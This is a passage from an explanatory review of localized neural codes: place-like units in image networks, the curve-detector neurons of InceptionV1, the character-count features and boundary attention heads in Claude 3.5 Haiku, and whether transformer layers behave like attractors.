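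Earlier work on the ring attractor used the equation behind this solution to describe a bump of activity across cells at one moment, whereas here the bump is one unit's response across many inputs. A layer can therefore have the tuning curves of a ring attractor without any connections that would hold a bump in place when the input stops.

Sengupta and colleagues derived similar fields for inputs on a sphere and for rotations in three dimensions. They also tested less symmetric data. Fields stayed localized on a ring bent into the outline of a rabbit, but when they bunched the points into four clusters, the tiling gradually changed into ordinary clustering, with each unit responding to one cluster. A related objective, applied to 100 pictures of a teapot from different angles, produced units that tiled the teapot's orientation, although the network received only the 23,028 numbers in each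 picture and not the angles. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) reports the same result with 100 spiking units and 71 pictures of a shoe, which was turned 5 degrees between pictures. Sengupta and colleagues also derived a version of their method that learns from one input at a time, which also tiled the ring and the sphere. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports that a later algorithm of the same kind tiled both evenly and unevenly sampled rings.

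The theorem applies to this family of objectives and doesn't cover a network trained to name objects, but other kinds of training also produce localized fields. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) trained networks in which every hidden unit was connected to every input. Some units learned to respond to one small part of the input, and others developed oscillating patterns. As the number of hidden units approached the number of inputs, the fields tiled the input. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), a network trained only to predict its next sensory observation developed both place-like and grid-like units without being given positions.

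Amil's autoencoder had localized fields but did not preserve similarity. In the sparse version, two pictures that looked alike could have quite different hidden activity. By contrast, Sengupta's units overlap, and a later layer can use the overlap to identify which inputs are neighbours. Units that hardly overlap behave more like a separate label for each group of pictures. Single tuning curves would show bumps in both cases, so checking whether neighbouring values produce similar activity requires comparing whole activity vectors.

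### From place-like units to a place code

Finding place-like units in an image network is probably only weak evidence that the network uses a place code. Suppose that 90 percent of networks that use a place code contain such units, and so do 80 percent of image networks that don't. Someone who began with even odds that a network uses a place code would move only to 53 percent after finding them. These figures are invented, but Luo's untrained networks suggest that the second is not small. The evidence would be much stronger if the units were more narrowly tuned, less dependent on heading or more evenly spread than those in an untrained network that receives the same pictures.

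Luo's probes don't show that VGG-16 itself uses information about place. The experimenters added the probes, and no part of the network requires the camera's position. To test how the network uses its place-like units, experimenters could change the units' activations and measure the effect on its object labels. Even a large effect wouldn't imply a place code, since the same units carry information about edges, textures and the objects in view.

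Amil and colleagues did intervene on single units, setting one sparse unit to its maximum and all the others to zero. The decoder then produced a picture that closely resembled the training images. For the decoder, the unit therefore represents a particular view. But the decoder doesn't output position, so the experiment can't show that the unit represents a place.

They also trained agents to solve tasks in the four environments, with either the sparse or the dense code as input. If compact place fields were important for navigation, the sparse agents should have had an advantage. The sparse agents did better in one environment, seemed to do worse in two and did equally well in the fourth. Four tasks and one learning algorithm are too few to rank the codes, but the dense agents evidently did not need place-like units.

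## Curve detectors in an image classifier

The clearest localized code that researchers have found in an image network is for the orientation of curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in 3b, a middle layer of InceptionV1, which is a convolutional network from 2014 trained to sort photographs into categories. Each neuron responds to curved edges that face a particular way. Because the network is convolutional, the curve can be anywhere in the picture. Nothing in the training refers to curves, yet Cammarata and colleagues found neurons of this kind in every vision model they examined in detail.

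### A variable with no ends

The orientation of a curve is the direction in which it bulges, and it repeats every 360 degrees. The orientation of a straight line repeats every 180 degrees because a half turn leaves the line unchanged, while the same turn makes a curve bulge the opposite way, as when an opening parenthesis becomes a closing one.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) found the same difference inside InceptionV1. Gorton trained a variant of the SAE on layer 3b's responses to 16 rotations of each picture and their mirror images. This variant gives every feature a separate direction for each version of the picture. For curve features, these directions matched only after a full turn, but for a line feature they also matched after half a turn.

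A localized code on a circle avoids one problem of the ten-unit code for the numbers 0 to 100, whose estimates were wrong near the ends of the range. However, averaging the units' centres no longer works. If detectors at 350 and 10 degrees respond equally, the average of their centres is 180 degrees, which is the opposite direction. The remedy is to treat each detector as an arrow that points in its preferred direction $\theta_i$ and has a length equal to its response $r_i$. The estimate is the direction of the sum of the arrows:

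$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_i r_i\sin\theta_i,\ \sum_i r_i\cos\theta_i\Big),$$

where atan2 gives the angle of an arrow from its vertical and horizontal parts. For the two detectors at 350 and 10 degrees, it gives 0.

### The tuning of the ten neurons

Cammarata and colleagues first rotated photographs and recorded all the curve neurons at once. Each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. Photographs allow little control over anything except rotation, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied the orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings activated a neuron more strongly than almost any photograph, up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference.

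Neuron 3b:379, the most closely studied of the ten, stops responding when a curve is about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, so its receptive field is about 90 degrees wide. If all ten neurons had fields this wide and were evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, any curve would activate two or three of them.

The width also depends on the curve's radius. A sharply bent curve activates a neuron over a wider range of orientations than a shallow one, because its edge turns through more directions. An arc 30 pixels long turns through 29 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but through 115 degrees if its radius is 15. A straight edge produces a weak response in a narrow band of orientations. One neuron's response therefore isn't enough to separate the effects of orientation and radius, though the pattern across several neurons might be.

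The detectors' responses are also less smooth than their average tuning curves. Barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius sometimes changed a response by several standard deviations, which is why Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile.

The case for a localized code is still unusually strong, because individual neurons show the bump-shaped responses. Researchers can observe these responses without training a sparse autoencoder, so its sparsity penalty can't have produced them.

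*Curve Detectors* doesn't compare the trained network with an untrained one, so it doesn't show how much of the tuning came from training. A 90-degree field is half as wide as the bump that a ReLU produces from a random direction through a plain circle, but a negative bias would narrow that bump too. Still, chance seems an unlikely explanation for a whole family of such selective neurons, especially as InceptionV1 has other such families. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), for example, describes neurons in different orientations that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one.

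### What else activates a curve neuron

The drawn curves activated 3b:379 without any clock, which is evidence against it being a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. The neuron also responded to drawn angles when either arm lined up with its preferred curve. It responded more strongly as the experimenters rounded the corner, so it prefers curves to other shapes that face the same way.

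Cammarata studied how the neuron responds to ordinary pictures by labelling more than 800 of them by hand, without looking at its activations. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, no curve, and curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. Pictures with different labels mostly produced activations in different ranges, and curves produced the strongest.

But strong activations are rare. The neuron responds in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the pictures that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that make the neuron misfire.

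The evidence for labelling errors comes from attribution, which multiplies the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379. Many pictures made from the results revealed subtle curves that the labels had missed. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the pictures are made using the neuron's own weights, which already favour curves. Some of the remaining 45 percent could be a real response to something else.

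### How lines become a curve detector

The weights explain the tuning in a way that recordings alone can't. A simplified curve detector takes input from line detectors at three points in a picture, on the left, in the middle and on the right. An arc that bulges upward rises at 30 degrees on the left, is level in the middle and falls at 30 degrees on the right. Each line detector responds with $\max(0, \cos 2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the angle between the line and the detector's preferred direction.

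The curve neuron gives a weight of 1 to the three line detectors that match this arc and a weight of −1 to the two that match the sides of an arc bulging downward.

| Picture | Input from matching lines | Input from opposing lines | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc bulging upward | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight level line | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arc bulging downward | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

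Without the negative weights, the neuron would respond with 1 to the downward arc, because both arcs are level in the middle. Cammarata and colleagues found a similar effect in two earlier layers, where curve neurons respond to one range of orientations and, more weakly, to the range 180 degrees away. They call these weaker responses echoes. The echoes are gone by layer 3b.

Inhibition seems to help keep the curve detector 3b:379 from responding to curves that face the wrong way. Its activation before ReLU tends to be near zero for images without arcs and is most negative for curves facing the wrong way. Activations in the previous layer can't be negative, so these curves must activate neurons to which 3b:379 has negative weights.

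*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of explanation by building a replacement. It derives the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then implements it in a small network with hand-written weights, which builds up from lines and edges to curves over five layers. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones, which is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to produce the tuning. The artificial neurons did not handle colours and textures well, though, so the natural circuit must do something more.

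Neither the recordings nor the replacement shows how the rest of InceptionV1 uses the curve neurons. Cammarata and colleagues claim a causal link because adjusting a picture to maximise a neuron's activation always produces curves, but that link is from the picture to the neuron, not from the neuron to later layers. The next layer contains detectors for spirals and other complex shapes, and one apparent curve detector there turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans, so curve neurons could plausibly feed into these. To test this, experimenters could give the ten neurons the activations that a curve at another orientation would produce and check whether the later shape detectors and the network's labels change accordingly.

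### Gaps between the neurons

The ten neurons don't cover the circle evenly. A plot of their tuning has two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. Cammarata and colleagues point out that "double curve" detectors, neurons that respond to curves at two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps.

A gap between preferred orientations can distort the estimate of a curve's orientation, as an invented example shows. Suppose detectors have preferred orientations of 0, 36 and 108 degrees, and each detector's response falls linearly from 1 at its preferred orientation to 0 at 45 degrees away. For a curve at 66 degrees, summing arrows that point in the preferred orientations, with lengths equal to the responses, gives an estimate of 46 degrees. Adding a detector at 72 degrees brings the estimate to 64.5 degrees.

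Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to look for the orientations that the neurons seemed to miss. This approach is based on the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Gorton gave the SAE for layer 3b eight times as many features as inputs and trained it only on the part of the layer where the curve neurons are concentrated. Gorton then tested its features on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

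The SAE also split one of the double curve neurons mainly into three features. Two each responded to one orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses, partly determines how localized the features look.

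Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples, but does not count the new curve detectors or test whether changing them affects the network. The extra features also need careful interpretation, because Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by tiling even a plain circle with more features.

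That problem mostly affects features that lie between two neurons with overlapping fields, because the SAE could build them from those neurons alone. The ten neurons can't distinguish between orientations to which none of them responds, so a feature tuned to one of those orientations must rely on other neurons in the layer. Features in the gaps are therefore evidence that layer 3b represents more orientations than its ten clean curve neurons do, though not that the network treats each of those orientations as a separate unit.

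### Ringing among the curve features

Gurnee and colleagues report that Gorton also found ripples in the manifold of InceptionV1's curve features, as Olah had predicted. They compare the ripples to the ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts, which they attribute to packing many values into a few dimensions.

Ten evenly spaced neurons with identical bump-shaped responses would not produce ringing. As the difference in orientation between two curves grew, the similarity between their activation vectors would fall until no neuron responded to both, then stay level. Subtracting the average activation would make that level negative, but the similarity still wouldn't rise again. The similarity between the neurons' own directions can't ring either, because each neuron is a separate coordinate and all the directions are perpendicular.

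The ripples therefore suggest that the curve code is more than a simple tiling by ten neurons. Packing is a natural explanation, but echoes would also make the vectors for opposite curves more similar. Measuring the similarity at every angle would help distinguish these explanations, because an echo should raise it only near 180 degrees.

### Orientation in the visual cortex

In the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, cells that prefer similar orientations lie together in columns, and the preferred orientation mostly changes gradually from one column to the next. The order of neurons in a layer of InceptionV1 is arbitrary, because rearranging them along with their weights would leave the network's output unchanged. The cortical cells respond to bars and edges, whose orientation repeats after 180 degrees. The closest counterparts to these cells in image networks are first-layer units.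 *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports that these units often prefer particular orientations after training.

For curves, a later visual area called V4 may be a better comparison. InceptionV1's curve neurons respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. Cammarata and colleagues cite weak evidence of a similar preference in a macaque V4 neuron. A circle with lines pointing outward was one of the pictures it responded to most strongly.

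The brain doesn't cover orientations evenly either. Henderson and Serences (2021) describe how the visual cortex over-represents horizontal and vertical orientations, and how this bias grows with age. They also describe how raising kittens or mice among contours of a single orientation can change which orientations the animals' cells prefer. The gaps in InceptionV1 might likewise come from its training photographs, most of which are upright. If so, the gaps should shrink in a network trained on randomly rotated photographs.

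## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-studied localized code in a language model represents how many characters the current line of text contains so far. Unlike the orientation of a curve, which is visible in a picture, this count isn't given in the input. Gurnee and colleagues first published their study of the code in October 2025. They traced the count from the layers that compute it to the layers that use it, so they could also examine what a network does with such a code, which was mostly unknown in the earlier cases.

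### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines with a fixed maximum width, so predicting the next token includes predicting where lines end. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only an identifying number for each token, which doesn't include the token's length. The model has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last line break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

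The main example is a passage about aluminum with lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished line ends in "called" and has 42 characters. The word "aluminum" and the space before it would take the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a matching passage about tin, the line would reach only 46.

To measure the code over many values, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, breaking only between words. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, giving newlines a high probability in the right places by the third line.

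### Ten features for the count

They searched for the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced crosscoders because information often stays in the residual stream for many layers. An SAE reads and reconstructs a single layer, so describing a whole model takes one SAE per layer, and the same information appears as a separate feature in each. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, three features could replace 13 SAE features.

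Gurnee and colleagues used a "weakly causal" crosscoder with 10 million features. Each feature $i$ reads one layer, $\ell_i$, and helps to rebuild that layer and all later ones. It has a separate direction $d_i^m$ for each layer $m$ that it rebuilds. Leaving out constant terms in the reconstruction, this gives

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot a^{\ell_i}+b_i),\qquad \hat a^{m}=\sum_{i:\,\ell_i\le m} f_i\,d_i^{m}.$$

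Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_m\|a^m-\hat a^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_{m\ge \ell_i}\|d_i^m\|.$$

A feature can therefore keep its meaning while its direction changes from layer to layer. As with an SAE, the penalty favours sparse activity, so any tiling could be partly a product of the dictionary. However, Gurnee and colleagues found very similar receptive fields with dictionaries of three sizes.

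In the aluminum passage, two features active on "called" seemed to respond to counts of about 35–55 and 45–65. To find others, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average activation of every feature at each count. They found ten features in the model's first layers with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each responds to a limited range of counts, the ranges overlap, and for most counts, about two features are active. Selecting smooth curves favours features with clear peaks, so this result doesn't show how many other features respond to the count less regularly.

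### Why the fields widen

The receptive fields widen as the count grows. If two of ten features are active at each of 150 counts, the average field is 30 characters wide, whereas the two fields found on "called" are each about 20 characters wide. Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening to number perception in humans and animals, where tuning is also broader for larger numbers.

The way the model counts may explain part of the effect. As described below, its first layers estimate the character count partly by multiplying the number of tokens by a typical token length. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, the error of such an estimate would be about 8 characters after ten tokens and 14 after thirty. With errors that large, narrow fields would be of little use late in a line.

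How often each count occurs could also matter. Every line passes through a count of 10, but only the longest reach 145, so a model or dictionary would benefit more from distinguishing small counts finely. The sparse units that Amil and colleagues trained on tones also clustered around the most common tone frequencies. These explanations lead to different predictions, because accumulated error grows roughly with the square root of the count, while an effect of how often counts occur should depend on the mix of line widths in the training text.

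### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the residual stream without using the features. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. The first six components explained 95 percent of the variance. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

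The curve's low dimension isn't strong evidence by itself, since the first six principal components of a random walk capture about 91 percent of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues found more specific evidence by reconstructing the activations from only the ten features and averaging them in the same way. The reconstructed curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

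Two active features can produce a curve instead of a straight line, depending on how one's activation falls as the other's rises. If their directions are perpendicular and one falls as $\cos t$ while the other rises as $\sin t$, their sum keeps a constant length and moves along an arc. If the activations changed linearly instead, the sum would follow a straight line and be 29 percent shorter at the midpoint. The features' activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku roughly follow the sinusoidal pattern.

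The linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts, and its root mean squared error after layer 1 was 5 characters. This is too imprecise to distinguish reliably between a line of 50 characters and one of 51. Many line-break decisions don't need such precision, because they are close only when the next word would end near the limit. Later layers also sharpen the estimate.

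### Why similarity rings

When two counts are close, their average vectors point in similar directions. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, called ringing, in the average activations, the weights of the 150 probe outputs and the directions of the features. Because it appears in all three, the ringing is less likely to be an artifact of the PCA plots.

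Ringing appears when many values share a few dimensions. The simplest case places the values around a circle and asks for vectors that are similar for neighbours and perpendicular for all other pairs. The desired similarity is then a narrow peak $s(d)$, where $d$ is the angle between two values. Any symmetric function of this kind is a sum of waves:

$$s(d)=a_0+a_1\cos d+a_2\cos 2d+a_3\cos 3d+\dots$$

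If none of the coefficients are negative, vectors with exactly this similarity exist. The vector for each value $\theta$ has coordinates $\sqrt{a_0}$, $\sqrt{a_1}\cos\theta$, $\sqrt{a_1}\sin\theta$, $\sqrt{a_2}\cos2\theta$, $\sqrt{a_2}\sin2\theta$ and so on. The dot product of the vectors for $\theta$ and $\varphi$ is $s(d)$, because $\cos m\theta\cos m\varphi+\sin m\theta\sin m\varphi=\cos m(\theta-\varphi)$.

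A narrow peak needs many waves, and each one takes two dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps the waves with the largest coefficients, which for a smooth peak are the slowest. Keeping the constant and two waves takes five dimensions. With equal weight on each dimension, the vector for $\theta$ is

$$v(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big),$$

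and the similarity between two values is

$$s(d)=\frac{1+2\cos d+2\cos 2d}{5}.$$

| Separation | 2 cos *d* | 2 cos 2*d* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.62 | −1.62 | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.62 | −1.62 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 180° | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The missing high-frequency waves would have cancelled the ripples outside the peak. Without them, the similarity turns negative and then rises to 0.2 on the far side of the circle.

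Gurnee and colleagues got the same result from a simulation that included no formula for waves. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes such curves as optimal, but this holds only if other information competes with the count for space in the residual stream. The stream has far more than six dimensions, and a model that used 150 of them for the count could avoid ringing.

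### One code with two descriptions

In the table, the similarity is exactly zero at 72 and 144 degrees, so the five vectors for 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees are perpendicular to one another. They can serve as axes for the five-dimensional space.

The code is localized along these axes. The coordinate of $v(\theta)$ on the axis for 72 degrees is $s(\theta-72°)$, which peaks at 72 degrees and is small far from it. Suppose each axis has a feature that activates only when the coordinate exceeds 0.2. This threshold removes the ripples and leaves one bump per feature, 120 degrees wide. The five bumps cover the circle, and any angle activates one or two features.

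Along the original axes, the same vectors form a sum of periodic codes. One coordinate is constant, two go through one cycle around the circle, and another two go through two cycles. The two descriptions differ only by a rotation, so neither is more correct until someone specifies the axes.

The character count is less regular than this example. It has two ends, its fields widen, and ten features represent it in about six dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Even so, waves describe its curve well, explaining at most 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

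The activations of the ten features specify the count, and so does a position along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this relationship a duality of features and manifolds. The two descriptions differ in how easily researchers can find and use them. Researchers can train a dictionary of features without knowing the variable in advance. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and intervening without features and made little progress, partly because their probes targeted a mixture of token position and line width, and it was the features that led them to the right variables.

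But features make the explanation longer. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the line width, fully describing how one set affects the other takes up to 100 separate weights. Geometrically, the same interaction can be described as a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here because they could vary the count directly in synthetic text, which is much harder to do with a variable that nobody has identified.

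### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading principal components of the average vectors from one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. Their control, deleting a random subspace of equal size, has the weakness described earlier. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more convincing, because general damage to the layer should have worsened predictions of ordinary words too.

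They then replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum passage by swapping averages, as in the earlier formula. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. They made the replacement in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because features on both contributed to the prediction.

Together, these experiments show that later layers use something in this subspace that varies with the count, but they don't show whether those layers use the ten features as individual units. The attention heads that read the count provide better evidence on this question.

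### Comparing the count with the width

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to make a query and each earlier token's vector by another to make a key. The dot product of the query and each key is that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

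In Claude 3.5 Haiku, newline tokens carry features for the width of the line they end. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare this width with the current character count. They trained probes for both quantities and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe vectors. In the residual stream, the highest similarity was only about 0.25, for equal counts and widths. After a boundary head's query and key matrices were applied, it was almost 1, and the best match was between a count and a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no structure.

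The five-dimensional example explains how one matrix can do this for every width. Let $R$ rotate the two single-cycle coordinates by an angle $\varepsilon$ and the two double-cycle coordinates by $2\varepsilon$. Then $R\,v(\theta)=v(\theta+\varepsilon)$ for every $\theta$, so $R$ slides the whole curve along itself. If the count has angle $\theta$ and the width has angle $\varphi$, the score is

$$v(\varphi)\cdot R\,v(\theta)=s(\varphi-\theta-\varepsilon).$$

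The score peaks when the width exceeds the count by $\varepsilon$, whatever the width is. The head then attends to the newline, which indicates that the end of the line is near. Along the localized axes, a shift of 72 degrees moves each coordinate's value to the neighbouring coordinate.

Ringing adds small false peaks to the scores, but softmax suppresses them. If the head multiplies similarities by 10, for instance, a similarity of 1 receives about 3,000 times the weight of a similarity of 0.2.

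The rotation also helps answer the objection that a twisting curve in a PCA plot may be an artefact of smoothness. Most twisting curves, including those from the simulation, can't slide along themselves under a linear map. The model's weights align the two curves, which is hard to explain if the shape of the count curve serves no purpose.

### Several heads with different offsets

The output of one boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a head whose output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, which is the same ambiguity that any single bump-shaped tuning curve has.

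The model resolves this with several heads whose offsets differ, usually about three in a layer. The output of each head varies mainly along one direction, but they are sensitive to different ranges:

| Head | Characters remaining over which its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the values are evenly spaced. Two components account for 92 percent of the variance among the average activations for different numbers of characters remaining. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace again mainly harmed newline predictions, and replacing the value in it changed the prediction for the aluminum passage.

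The heads' attention to the newline peaks at different distances from the end of the line, forming overlapping tuning curves. These curves are the strongest evidence in the study that the model itself has a localized code. Attention heads are components of the network, and softmax acts on each head's scores separately, so these axes don't come from dictionary learning. However, the evidence covers only about three heads per layer and distances below 40 characters, and it doesn't show that the ten count features are equally natural units.

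### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near its final layers, the model has to combine the number of characters remaining with a prediction of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at about 90 percent of the model's depth for each combination of characters remaining and next-token length, from 1 to 15. The averages traced a curve for each quantity. The two curves lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bent only moderately.

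This arrangement makes the decision simple. With the number of characters remaining on the horizontal axis and the length of the next word on the vertical axis, a diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't. The aluminum passage has 8 characters remaining and needs 9, so it falls on the side where the word doesn't fit, while the tin passage needs only 4 and falls on the other side. A later unit can distinguish the two cases with a positive weight on one quantity and a negative weight on the other.

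On real text, a flat boundary taken from these averages identified newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from uncertainty about the next word. The averages also use the actual next word, which isn't always the one the model predicted.

Other features seem to ultimately determine whether the model outputs a newline. One late feature activates when the next word would overrun the line, raising the probability of a newline and lowering that of "aluminum". Others activate when the next word barely fits and make a newline less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did not explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

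Early layers represent up to 150 character counts with a sharply curved code that attention heads can rotate. By the last step, each subspace involves at most 15 values, and nearly straight, almost monotonic codes are enough for subtraction.

### How the first layers build the count

Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affected the character count four times as much as the MLPs, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Five heads in the model's first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

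Each of the layer 0 heads estimates the count from the distance to the last newline. At the start of a line, the head attends only to the newline. After a certain number of tokens, its attention begins to spread over recent tokens, and eventually it no longer attends to the newline. Tokens in the dataset are about 4 or 5 characters long, so the remaining attention to the newline gives a rough character count.

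For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends fully to the newline, adding evidence for counts of 5 to 20 characters and against counts of 30 to 80. By about eight tokens into the line, it has stopped attending to the newline, and its default estimate is 40 characters. It adjusts this estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to, with short tokens shifting it towards 10–35 and long ones shifting it upwards. Between these two stages, the head mixes the two estimates.

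Other heads begin and end this transition at different points. Each head's attention to the newline falls monotonically as the line of text grows, and its output lies almost on a straight line. The sum of several heads' outputs follows a curve, because each head moves the sum in its own direction over a different part of the line of text.

Monotonic heads can still combine to produce localized features, as the two monotonic brightness units did in the example with dots. If head A's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first four tokens and head B's does the same over the next four, a feature equal to A minus B peaks at the fourth token and returns to zero at the eighth.

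The heads in layer 1 repeat the calculation with the rough counts from layer 0 as an additional input. The peaks in the code become narrower from layer to layer, and the ringing grows stronger, as the derivation predicts for narrower peaks in the same number of dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues used this mechanism to make the model miscount. Some of the heads that attend to the last newline also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They then tested 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly resembled code or delimiters.

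The more a sequence distracted the heads, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a newline. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, though code-like characters may have had other effects, such as reducing the model's confidence that the passage was ordinary prose.

### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells on a one-dimensional track, and the boundary features, which represent the characters remaining, to cells that fire at a set distance from a wall. The second comparison fits well. When the maximum line width changes, the boundary features' fields should move with the end of the line, while the count features' fields should stay the same distance from its start. The boundary heads work this way at every width tested.

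The ten features resemble place cells less closely. Place cells often have several irregular fields in a large space, whereas each feature has only one field. The features' regular widening also resembles number perception more than it resembles the varied field sizes that Eliav and colleagues recorded in bats.

Animals and Claude 3.5 Haiku differ most in how they compute position. An animal in the dark relies on path integration, whereas the model can attend to every earlier token whenever it needs the count, so it doesn't have to keep a running total.

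### Is there an attractor?

Unlike a ring attractor, the mechanism proposed for Haiku has nothing that keeps a bump of activity in place. The heads make a new estimate of the count from the text at each token, so an error at one token need not affect the next, whereas an error in a ring attractor's heading persists until a landmark corrects it. Haiku's estimates aren't fully independent, because layer 1 can read counts that layer 0 computed at earlier tokens.

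Adding recurrence to transformers can make their codes more brain-like. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) gave transformers position codes that update recurrently, and these models reproduced both place cells and grid cells. Haiku's count features show that a transformer can form a localized code without this addition. They don't show whether grid cells can also form without it.

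An attractor might instead operate across layers, with each layer acting as a time step. In that case, later layers should undo changes that push activity off the curve and preserve changes along it.

The replacement experiment by Gurnee and colleagues tested changes along the curve. The new count changed the output, so later layers did not restore the original value. They did not report whether activity pushed off the curve returns to it.

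Experiments on other models have found that transformers can undo disturbances. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to a grid of points in the plane of its first two principal components. Activity tended to return towards its usual path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but results varied much more after changes at layers 0 and 31. The experiments used one prompt and did not test a continuous variable. Returning to a single path is also not enough for a continuous attractor, which must preserve many different values.

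*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the stream's projection onto the added direction decayed exponentially over later layers. This decay could be error correction, but a continuous attractor should have preserved the change if the direction lay along the curve of a variable.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a more selective kind of correction. They rotated activations in six models slightly towards various directions at an early layer and measured the effect near the end. Small rotations had little effect. The models were somewhat more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender, than to mixtures of two. They fitted the responses with an exponent $p$, which would be 2 if only the size of the change mattered, and found about 2.3 for these concepts.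 If the two directions are equally potent, an even mixture has to go about 5 percent further than either one alone to have the same effect, so the selectivity is small.

An attractor should damp noise while preserving meaningful changes. But if small changes have no effect in any direction, including along a variable's curve, nearby values will merge. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions in which small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries at which the output changes sharply. Untrained models lack these regions. This pattern resembles a set of separate stable states more than a continuous family of them.

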